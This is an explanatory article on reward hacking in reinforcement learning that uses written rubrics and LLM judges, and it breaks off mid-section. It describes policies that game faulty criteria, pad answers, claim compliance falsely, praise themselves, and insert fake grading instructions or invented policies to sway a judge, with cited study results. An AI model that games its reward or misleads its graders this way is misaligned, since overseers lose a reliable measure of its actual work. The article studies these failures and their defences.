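# Semantic loopholes in training rewards defined by written rubrics and LLM judges

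## How a written rubric and an LLM judge produce a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it write responses, scoring them, and adjusting the model so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short program can do the scoring by checking whether the answer matches the known result or the code passes its tests. Most of what people ask a language model can't be checked this way. For example, a short program can't measure the quality of a reply to a worried patient. Since 2025, developers have increasingly used a second language model to score such responses against criteria written in ordinary language.

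The model being trained is the *policy*. Its responses are graded against a *rubric*, a list of criteria that usually carry weights and apply to only one prompt. A second model, the *judge*, does the grading, and its verdicts are turned into a score called the *reward*. Training pushes the policy towards whatever raises the reward, whether or not the answers are better. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward while what it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. A *semantic loophole* is a way of doing this that depends on how the judge interprets the rubric, the grading instructions or the response, so it can exist even when the code has no bugs.

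### One training step

Take an invented prompt: a user has spilled red wine on a wool rug and asks how to get it out. The policy writes a group of answers, commonly eight or sixteen. Someone has prepared four criteria for this prompt, and for every answer the judge says yes or no to each of them. Two of the answers might fare like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Careful answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
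| Tells the reader to blot the stain, not rub it | +5 | yes | yes |
| Tells the reader to test any cleaning product on a hidden patch | +3 | no | yes |
| Recommends cold water | +2 | yes | yes |
| Recommends chlorine bleach | −4 | no | no |
| **Score** | | **11/14** | **14/14** |

The careful answer is to blot with a white cloth, dab on cold water and keep going until the cloth comes away clean. It uses no cleaning product, so it doesn't include a patch test. The padded answer has twenty tips. They cover every positive item on the rubric, but one of them is to finish by drying the spot with a hot iron, which can set the stain permanently.

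A negative weight marks something a good answer should avoid, and a response collects those points by avoiding it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a reward that comes to this in words:

R = (sum of w·g over the positive criteria + sum of |w|·(1 − g) over the negative criteria) ÷ (sum of |w| over all criteria)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. The careful answer gets 5 + 0 + 2 + 4 = 11 out of 14, or 0.79. The padded answer gets all 14. A blank reply would get 4 out of 14, since it doesn't recommend bleach.

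Other groups set up the sum differently, but the resulting rewards are mostly similar. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, phrase pitfalls positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so that a yes always earns points. They weight essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and pitfalls at 0.9. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) keeps the negative wording, asks the judge whether the pitfall is present, and then inverts the verdict. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses no weights. Its reward is the share of items satisfied, minus 1 if the solution exceeds 750 words or lacks the required tags.

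The judge can also combine the criteria into a score itself. In a second version of their method, Gunjal and colleagues show it all the criteria at once and ask for a single rating from 1 to 10. This version did best in their experiments, but a single rating doesn't show which criteria earned the points.

### From scores to advantages

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the usual method for turning these scores into updates. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a less resource-intensive variant of PPO, an older algorithm that needs a second network about as large as the policy to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. It subtracts that average from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the response's *advantage*. The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is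 negative.

Suppose the judge scores each of eight responses as 1 (accept) or 0 (reject), and accepts one. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the accepted response has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.354, or about 2.5, and the other seven get about −0.35 each. If the judge accepts six of the eight, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.463, so each accepted response gets only about 0.5 and each rejected one about −1.6. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives the advantage of an accepted response in a group of eight as √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), where q is the share the judge accepts. Published figures can differ slightly because, as *OR Else* (2026) points out, the estimate depends on how the software calculates the standard deviation. The numbers above divide the sum of squared deviations by seven. Dividing by eight gives accepted responses advantages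 of 2.65 in the first example and 0.58 in the second.

So a rare success gets more than four times the weight of a common one. That makes sense if the success is real, because a correct answer to a hard question is worth learning from. But the calculation gives the same weight to a rare trick that earns the same reward. If all eight responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

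Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of a lead from the calculation. In the rug example, if seven of the eight answers are careful ones that score 11/14 and the other is the padded answer, which scores 14/14, the padded answer leads by only three points in fourteen. After the division, it has an advantage of 2.5, exactly what it would have had if the other seven had scored zero, and the careful answers each have an advantage of −0.35. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as one of GRPO's biases, since questions on which the rewards vary little get larger advantages.

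GRPO then applies a response's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in it, so the tokens about the hot iron get the same advantage as those about the cold water.

Two mechanisms limit how far an update can move the policy. Clipping removes the gain from changing a token's probability too much in one update. A penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output has moved from that of a reference copy, keeps the policy near that copy. The KL penalty is optional. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* dropped it to encourage exploration, and Lyu and colleagues also trained without it.

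### Other jobs for a judge

Besides scoring responses against a rubric, a judge in training can compare a response with a reference answer. In the set-up Lyu and colleagues study, the judge sees a mathematics question, the known answer and the policy's answer, and decides whether the policy's answer is correct. A judge can also give an overall verdict without itemised criteria, either by grading a response or by choosing between two.

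These arrangements leave different decisions to the judge. When it matches answers, the judge decides only whether the answer is correct, so a loophole is anything that gets a "correct" verdict without a correct answer. When it gives an overall grade, the judge decides nearly everything about quality, so any preference it has for length or confidence can affect the grade. A rubric deliberately moves many of those decisions to the person or model that wrote the criteria, which also builds the writer's omissions into the reward.

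Gunjal and colleagues compared three kinds of reward by training on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and testing on 1,000 others. A policy trained on direct 1–10 grades scored 23.9%, one trained on grades given against a reference answer scored 31.7%, and one trained with a rubric for each prompt scored 35.9%. These scores may overstate the gain from rubrics, because HealthBench is itself a rubric test and GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the results. In the main experiments, the relative gain over direct grading reached 31% on HealthBench but only 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test where the judge has much less influence on the score.

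They also tested rubrics by giving judges of several sizes pairs of answers, one approved by a practitioner and one deliberately altered for comparison. Every judge scored the approved answer higher more often with a rubric than without one, and the smallest judges gained most. The gain for small judges matters for the budget, because scoring 16 responses to a prompt separately on each of 7 to 20 criteria takes 112 to 320 verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues give cost as part of the reason weak, cheap judges remain common.

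### Where the practice came from

Training on a model's reading of written principles goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a method for training a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. The researchers wrote 16 principles, drew one at random for each comparison, and asked a model which of two responses fitted it better. Those choices trained a preference model, a network that gives any response a score, and that score became the reward. The method had no checklist or weighting, but it already relied on a model to interpret text written by people. Models trained for too long on this reward responded too harshly to harmful prompts, or included stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most of their replies to them.

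Two months earlier, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had measured this kind of decline under controlled conditions. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and called its score "gold". This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels, then optimized policies against these proxies while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

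For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed R = d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Roughly, α measures the initial gain and β measures how fast it erodes. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). Training the proxy on more data gave higher gold scores and a milder decline. Larger policies did not overoptimize more than smaller ones.

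It would be a mistake to apply those constants to rubric training, because the proxies were networks trained to output one number and even the "gold" standard was a model. The general shape seems more robust. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites later work that found the same rise and fall in direct optimization methods, which use no reward model.

Rubrics originated in education and reached AI training through benchmarks. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), they served mainly to evaluate language models up to 2023, and became reward signals on a large scale only in 2025 and 2026. Two papers from July 2025 did much to establish the method. In one of them, *Rubrics as Rewards*, from the data company Scale AI, Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write the criteria from reference answers for about 20,000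 medical and 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, and GRPO updated the policy.

The other, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), which came partly from Apple, turned 130,000 user instructions into lists of yes/no questions with importance weights. Its judge scored each item from 0 to 100, averaged over 25 samples, and a small program helped with items that code could check, such as the number of commas. Training then used direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, so the system did not use GRPO's groups or advantages. Reward hacking still occurred. In early experiments, the trained models sometimes produced a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. The fix was to add a criterion to every checklist, at the maximum weight, requiring the answer to address the request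 directly.

The practice spread fastest where a good answer has to do several things at once and no program can check them. A medical answer should be correct, complete and safe to act on. A request for scientific help may have no single right answer. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, attribute the practice's appeal partly to interpretability and control, because a developer can read why a response scored as it did and change what counts. In creative writing, *RLMR* (2025) combined a reward for writing quality with a check on whether the text followed the user's constraints.

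Expert criteria are expensive, however. HealthBench needed 262 physicians to write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, and Chen and colleagues see that cost as the direct reason for having models write rubrics instead. *ImpossibleRubrics* (September 2026) opens with the remark that rubrics "are quietly becoming reward functions".

### Rubric gaps and judge errors

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) formally define reward hacking in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They treat the judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias term and noise. Hacking occurs when the average bias rises during training while average true quality stays flat or falls. This is broader than the definition of overoptimization in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, which requires true reward to fall. The definition of hacking is clear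 but hard to apply directly, because nobody can observe true quality. It also attributes all hacking to the judge, which isn't always the cause.

The judge graded every line of the earlier padded answer about the rug correctly. The answer tells the reader to blot, mentions the hidden patch and the cold water, and never recommends bleach. It scored 14/14 because the rubric has no criterion about heat. This is a *rubric gap*, a fault in the criteria that lets a bad response pass even when the judge applies them correctly. A professional carpet cleaner grading only by this rubric would have to award the same 14 points.

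A third answer might say only to "take care with cleaning products on wool", and the judge might still tick the hidden-patch criterion. The answer would then gain 3/14 that it didn't earn, because it mentions no patch and no test. This is a *judge error*, a verdict that credits a criterion the response does not meet. The rubric is fine here, and a more accurate judge would solve the problem.

If true quality could be put on the same scale as the reward, the two faults would simply add up:

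reward − true quality = (reward − score under correct verdicts) + (score under correct verdicts − true quality)

The first bracket is the judge's contribution and the second is the rubric's. In practice, the two can be hard to separate. For example, if an answer says that some people swear by cold water, it is unclear whether the answer recommends cold water. If the judge leniently decides that it does, the mistake might lie in the judgment or in a loosely written criterion.

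Mahmoud and colleagues found both faults, which they call "verifier failure" and "rubric-design limitations", in training runs on medical and scientific questions. To look for judge errors, they had stronger judges apply the same rubric to the same responses. This comparison can't reveal gaps in the rubric, because the stronger judges use the same criteria, so the researchers also asked judges to assess the responses without a rubric.

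## Criteria that can be met without a good answer

The rug rubric let a bad answer through because it had no criterion about heat. Existing criteria can also fail because of their wording. The table gives an invented example of each of four faults, all for the same rug prompt. Every answer in the last column is poor but loses no points.

| Fault | Criterion as written | Poor answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
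| Missing requirement | (nothing about heat) | "Finish by drying the spot with a hot iron." |
| Loose wording | Considers what the rug is made of | "Different materials need different care." |
| Two reasonable readings | Recommends blotting and cold water or a professional cleaner | "Call a professional cleaner next week." |
| Surface sign | Mentions tannins | "Red wine contains tannins, so scrub hard with hot water." |

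The third criterion's answer passes if the judge reads the criterion as "(blotting and cold water) or a professional cleaner", but fails if the judge reads it as "blotting and (cold water or a professional cleaner)", because the answer never mentions blotting.

The tannin criterion is precise, but an answer can mention tannins and still give terrible advice. Its writer took the mention as a sign of understanding wine stains. The writer of the loose criterion wanted the right thing, advice suited to wool, but the word "considers" sets almost no standard.

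### How common the faults are

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubric faults into nine types. These include missing criteria, subjective language and criteria that a response can game. Others, such as needlessly strict requirements, mostly hurt good answers.

In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) applied an eight-type version of this list to HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. By majority vote of five LLM judges, 89.1% of the conversations lacked a criterion for something the prompt required. The benchmark has only about two criteria per conversation, so they were unlikely to cover everything. The judges also disagreed a lot about where the faults were. The share of rubrics that a response could game ranged from 1.6% to 41.9%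 depending on the judge, so such rates are not exact.

Model-written rubrics leave out criteria too. *RubricBench* (2026) compares them with human-written rubrics. The best method recovered 53.8% of the human criteria, and it started from high-level criteria that people had curated.

Loose wording is harder to count because it's difficult to separate from careless judging. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient with a new stent who asks how often to have checkups and whether that depends on where they live. The response notes that guidelines differ by region but gives no schedule. If the criterion is "asks for the patient's location", a judge that awards the point has made a mistake. If the criterion is "considers the patient's location", the judge can reasonably award the point, and the criterion is at fault.

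Fan and Yoon tested how much credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 training responses that had passed and had GPT-5.5 delete everything one criterion required, leaving the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before, and GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, as a control, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. So for GPT-4o-mini, deleting the required content reduced credit by only 11 percentage points more than deleting generic statements. The results depend on GPT-5.5 having deleted everything relevant, and the test didn't measure how much of the problem better wording would fix.

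A criterion that requires "at least one of the following" gives full credit for the first item, so a policy gains nothing by covering the rest. Dixit and Hosseini split such criteria into separate items, divided the points equally among them and regraded the same responses. Scores on the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 points. Splitting criteria that required "all of the following" raised scores by 18.9 points, because responses could now earn partial credit. The ranking of the six models they compared didn't change. They also point out that "at least one" may be what the physician meant. The incentive is worse for penalties, because a response that commits one listed fault gets the full penalty and can commit the others without losing more points.

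Finally, a rubric's weights can be wrong even when every criterion is sound. Aich and colleagues had GPT-5.5 play five experts for each task and vote on which criteria were essential, then compared the votes with the weights in 60 rubrics written by human experts. Of the 48 rubrics they could score this way, 10 tended to give more weight to the less essential criteria. They also calculated that a response that failed only the essential criterion with the lowest weight would keep 95% of the score on average.

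### What judges credit by mistake

To see how a policy responds to faults in rubrics and judges, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated criteria. They trained two policies in each domain, using the same settings except for the judge.

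The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. The reference judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, chosen from three model families so that the result wouldn't depend on one developer's model. Before training, the researchers compared each candidate judge with the panel's majority vote on answers from the untrained model:

| Training judge | Agreement, medical | Wrongly credited, medical | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, science |
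|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |

The "wrongly credited" columns show shares of all verdicts. The figures would be higher as false-positive rates, which this report defines as shares of the criteria the panel rejected.

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply in both domains, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. With the strong judge, the two scores stayed close together. The researchers also developed an exploitation rate and a diagnostic based on the policy's own log-probabilities to track the divergence. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, the training reward rose while the score from three stronger judges fell. This happened with both GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-5.4-mini.

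Mahmoud and colleagues then collected all 53,447 cases across the four runs in which the training judge credited a criterion and all three panel members rejected it. These errors fell into three types. One rubric item requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood. The invented answers below show how each type of error could arise on that item.

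| Judge error | Share of cases | Answer that might get the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting a compound criterion that the answer only partly meets | 36.0% | "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass." |
| Treating unstated content as stated | 34.6% | "A lower haemoglobin reading is often normal in pregnancy." |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | "Blood volume changes a great deal in pregnancy." |

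The first answer leaves out dilution. The second gives a consequence, and the judge fills in the explanation. The third is only on the right topic. The most common specific error, at 32.9% of all cases, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. The next most common, at 21.1%, was accepting an answer because it matched the broad topic.

The partly met criteria are striking because the grading prompt explicitly required the judge to return "true" only if the response met every part of a criterion. The prompt made an exception for examples introduced by "such as", "for example" or "including", where one example is enough. If a rubric writer puts "including" before three things that a safe answer needs, the response has to include only one of them.

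The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly identical and hardly changed between medicine and science or over the course of training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect general limits of checking rubrics rather than one model's weaknesses. That is plausible, but the rubrics could explain part of the similarity. Both judges in a domain graded against the same rubrics, and a collection with many compound criteria gives any judge many chances to credit an answer that meets only part of one. Models also sorted the errors. GPT-5.4 described each error in a sentence, and GPT-5.4-nano assigned the sentence to a category. Either way, someone who switches to a stronger judge should expect fewer errors, but of the same kinds.

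The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with pass/fail labels from medical and science experts, about 3,200 in each domain. They used macro-F1, which averages a judge's scores on passes and on fails so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. The panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so by this measure it was about as good as the panel members. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, at 76.3 and 74.5. Counting only unanimous rejections makes the error count conservative, but it doesn't remove mistakes that all three panel members share.

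### When the judge is right and the answer is worse

To look for rubric gaps, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the medical policy trained with the strong judge to those of the base model it was trained from. The panel judged the pairs both with and without the rubric. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it didn't.

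The ratings without a rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, give an idea of what changed:

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Answers grew from about 2,100 to about 5,800 characters. All three panel members separately rated the trained model higher on completeness and lower on correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality.

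Training with the weak judge lowered the overall rating by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong judge. (These figures differ slightly from the table's because they come from a separate analysis of all four runs.) The stronger judge therefore removed about half of the decline in medicine and most of it in science, but the trained policy still scored below its starting point in both domains.

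The instructions for judging without a rubric probably account for some of the reversal. Judges had to pay special attention to factual errors and score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Correctness ratings also depended on the number of mistakes, with one or two minor errors earning a 5 and five or more earning a 1. A longer answer with the same proportion of errors contains more of them, so it gets a lower rating.

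Among answers to the same prompt at different points in training, those that met more of the criteria that reward including something also made more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with meeting these criteria (−0.01). The trained policy seems to make more mistakes mainly because it says more, but its answers are still worse for a patient who may act on any one of those claims.

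Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is an imbalance in what the rubrics reward. They had a model classify 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts by what each one tells the judge to check. Items that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, and items that penalize faults carried 8.6%. (The remainder fitted neither group.)

| What the item checks | Share of weight | Met by base model | Met by trained model |
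|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of things | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Absence of something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Correctness of the answer's claims | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

This could produce long answers, because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain but not every false or irrelevant thing it might say. An item that requires a specific statement checks only that fact. A policy that adds ten more claims might meet another criterion, and if some of the claims are false, the most it can lose on the correctness items is 3.6% of the weight on average. Safety disclaimers had the largest gain, and a policy can add the same disclaimer to almost any medical answer.

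The evidence for this explanation is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train another policy with heavier penalties to see whether the answers stayed short and accurate, though they name this as a natural next step. They also ran each training configuration only once. The reversal is between two sets of judgments from the same panel of models, made under different instructions. The human experts labelled individual criteria, so no physician decided which model gave the better answers overall.

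The researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench, whose physician-written rubrics put 22.5% of the weight on faults, and found less disagreement. Among prompts where the panel had a clear majority both with and without the rubric, it preferred the trained model with the rubric and the base model without it on 33.0%, compared with 70.4% for the original medical prompts. This fits the explanation but adds less support than it might seem to, because the policy was still the one trained on the lopsided rubrics. Ratings made without the rubric also fell less on HealthBench (by 0.24 overall, against 1.02). The balance of HealthBench's criteria can't have caused that, so the prompts themselves must account for some of the difference.

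### Criteria with more than one reasonable reading

Each criterion so far has had a correct reading that a judge could apply or get wrong, but some criteria have none. Shan and Shao distinguish ambiguity, where a word such as "helpful" means different things to different users, from underspecification, where the criterion specifies what to evaluate but not how. They call it "linguistic reward hacking" when a response satisfies the literal wording of a criterion but violates its intended meaning. This definition requires an intended meaning that people can identify.

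Courts deal with this problem constantly, and He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, borrow from them. They imagine a set of reasonable interpreters, whose readings must rely on the text, have some legal or practical support and be free of contradictions. The more these interpreters disagree about a case, the more ambiguous the rule is for that case. The measure of disagreement is entropy:

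D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict y. If all five interpreters agree, D is zero. With logarithms to base 2, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97, close to the maximum of 1 for a yes/no question.

Five open-weight language models interpreted 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model's judgment differed from the others' on more than half of the conversations tested. For the requirement to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the judgments differed on more than 85%. Telling all the models to use the same method of interpretation usually reduced the disagreement, though how much depended on the rule.

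Disagreement among models is a useful sign that a rule may be unclear, but it can also come from a weak model. A panel can also agree on a reading that the rule's writer would reject. He and colleagues found that all five models leaned towards broad readings when nobody told them how to interpret a rule.

Human labels don't necessarily solve this problem. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish between forcing raters to pick one answer and letting them select every answer they consider reasonable. They model forced-choice labels as O = F(Eθ), where θ describes which answers raters would accept on careful reflection, E adds their mistakes, F describes how they choose when they may pick only one, and O is the resulting distribution of labels.

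Suppose 100 careful raters decide whether "some people swear by cold water" counts as recommending cold water. Thirty accept only "yes", thirty accept only "no" and forty think either is reasonable. If a quarter of those forty say "yes" when they have to choose, the vote is 40 to 60 and the official label is "no". If three quarters of them say "yes", the vote is 60 to 40 and the label is "yes". A judge that answers "no" is therefore marked right in the first case and wrong in the second, even though the raters understand the sentence the same way in both.

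This can affect which judge a developer picks. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models on rating toxic comments. The model they selected with the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for a comment to have several reasonable ratings.

More than a third of the 53,447 judge errors involve content that the training judge treated as stated and the panel did not. For some criteria, the judge's reading is plainly a mistake, but for others it depends on how explicit an answer has to be to "state" something, and two physicians might disagree about that too.

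### When a convenient reading counts as exploitation

Someone who picks the reading that suits them might be exploiting a loophole or might have misunderstood. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) tested language models to distinguish the two. In one experiment, they told a model to keep as many objects as possible but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. When asked separately, it always answered correctly that the user wanted more than one, so it hadn't simply misread the request.

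Another experiment used card-game rules of the form "A and B or C", which, like the rug criterion, can be grouped in two ways. Each rule appeared in two versions, and the grouping that won in one version lost in the other. A model that always groups the words the same way therefore averages 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. A score above 50 means that the model tends to choose the grouping that lets it win. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the ambiguity most, but its score was still far below 100.

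The results were uneven. Qwen models and reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 mostly gave away more than one object. In a tax version of the second experiment, many models judged that the government would prefer the taxpayer to pay less, so choosing the lower rate didn't clearly go against anyone's wishes. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and their instructions gave them the selfish goal. The study shows that models can exploit an ambiguity they recognize, but not how often training on a rubric leads them to do it.

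The payoff swap is a good test for a model that reads the rule, but a policy in training usually doesn't read it. In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy saw only the user's prompt, so it couldn't have chosen how to read the criteria. It produced varied answers, the judge's reading of the criteria determined which ones earned credit, and GRPO made those more likely. A policy can end up satisfying the most convenient reading of every criterion without representing any of them as ambiguous. Whether it knew what the rubric's writer meant is therefore the wrong test for reward hacking.

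A better test is whether the writer, or someone with the same expertise, would accept the answer after seeing it. The patient with the stent still doesn't know when to book a checkup, so crediting that answer for "considering" location rewards a failure, even if the answer fits some meaning of "considers". Courts have a similar standard. As He and colleagues explain, the absurdity doctrine lets a court disregard or modify a provision when applying it would lead to a result no reasonable person could endorse.

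Often, though, reasonable people would endorse an answer that meets the criterion. One carpet expert might accept an answer that says only to call a professional, while another insists on blotting first. If the rubric's writer never considered the question, the policy hasn't violated any intention, and calling its answer a hack just takes the second expert's side. Under the legal doctrine of void for vagueness, courts can refuse to enforce a rule that is too unclear to guide behavior. The equivalent for a training reward is to blame the criterion and have someone choose a reading before training starts. Otherwise the policy will learn whichever reading the judge rewards.

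## Answers written to persuade or instruct the judge

Some responses earn undeserved credit by including text that can influence the grading, such as a remark on how complete the answer is or a rule that supposedly excuses the model from answering. This can work because the judge has to read the response to grade it. Other responses earn undeserved credit because a criterion is faulty or the judge matches it too loosely.

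### One text with several authors

A judge's prompt combines text from the developer, the user and the policy. Most of the judges that Lyu and colleagues tested, for example, receive the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer as a single user message. Headings or markers often show where a response begins and ends, but the judge receives them as ordinary text, and a policy can write text that looks the same. The judge therefore has to infer from the content who wrote each sentence.

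Unlike an LLM judge, a teacher marking an exam can tell from the handwriting if it was the student who wrote "full marks" at the bottom of the page.

Suppose an answer about the wool rug leaves out the patch test. The policy could add any of the following:

| Kind of text | What it might add to the rug answer | What the judge might take it for |
|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | A remark that the advice is thorough | Evidence of quality |
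| Claim that the criteria are met | A statement that the answer covers patch testing | The patch test itself |
| Invented requirement or policy | A made-up ban on advice about cleaning products | A rule from the user or the platform |
| Text posing as instructions | A false end to the answer, followed by grading advice | Guidance from the developer |

The table lists the kinds from least to most serious. Self-praise can accompany a good answer, while a claim of compliance can replace part of the answer. An invented policy can make it seem right to give no answer at all. Fake instructions are the most serious because they don't have to relate to the question.

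A policy can learn to persuade or instruct the judge without seeing the judge's prompt, just as it can learn to exploit faulty criteria. Language models sometimes end an answer by describing how well it fits the request, and if the judge scores those answers even slightly higher, training reinforces the habit.

### Self-praise

Wang and colleagues list self-praise among the failures that developers of rubric-trained systems have reported. To study how policies find weaknesses in a judge, they built one with a known bias toward self-praise. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) describe encountering the problem early on, while training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. The policy began adding statements that it had followed every instruction, which misled the judge into giving high rewards.

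They made two changes. First, they fine-tuned the judge on evaluations by human experts, who had recorded a verdict and a reason for each criterion a response was graded on. They trained the judge to imitate these evaluations on about 5,000 prompts, then used reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more to reward it for agreeing with the experts. Its F1 score, which accounts for both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected criteria, rose from 0.515 to 0.728 on separate human labels, compared with 0.723 for OpenAI's o3-mini.

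Second, they added two criteria to every rubric. The response had to be clean, without odd artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation, and complete, without a cut-off last sentence. The reward was 1 if a response met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so a self-congratulating answer got 0. If the reward had been the share of criteria met, failing one of these two in a rubric of ten would have lowered the reward by only 0.1.

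He and colleagues write that the criteria fully addressed the problem in their experiments, and they support this by comparing outputs. Asked for five number jokes for a kindergarten class, the policy trained with the extra criteria wrote five jokes and stopped. The policy trained without them explained after most jokes which requirements the joke met, then revised one joke and repeated the list. They also compare the original and fine-tuned judges, using an invitation to a dragon-themed party. With the original judge, the policy finished the invitation and then rewrote it several times, supposedly to correct the number of exclamation marks.

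These examples show the behavior, but they don't show how often it occurred before or after the changes. The full method raised the score on the AdvancedIF benchmark from 51.4% to 58.1%, with o3-mini as the judge. On IFEval, where a program checks the answers, the score rose only from 89.9 to 90.0, though the model had little room to improve there.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, also wrote rules against this kind of text. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the K2 model judged its own responses in pairs, using several sets of rubrics. One set, meant to eliminate reward hacking, has two rules. A response must not open by complimenting the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is good or how it fulfilled the request. For tasks with detailed instructions, Moonshot added a separate "hack-check" to catch responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction.

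The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* acknowledges that the rules also discourage disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", so the model may sound more certain than it should. This drawback could outweigh the benefits in medicine, where a patient needs to know if the model is unsure about a dose. A safer rule would penalize claims about how well the response meets the request but allow doubts about the facts. The criterion in *AdvancedIF* is closer to this because it covers only very verbose self-evaluation.

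### Claims in place of content

A claim of compliance can do more damage than general praise because a judge can accept it in place of the content a criterion requires. One text that Lyu and colleagues tested on judges contains no answer, only a claim of authority that the answer is correct.

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found such claims while comparing two ways to prepare a model for rubric training. In one, the model learned to imitate complete answers written by a larger teacher model. In the other, it wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The teacher saw the rubric in both cases. Both models then trained with GRPO on science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

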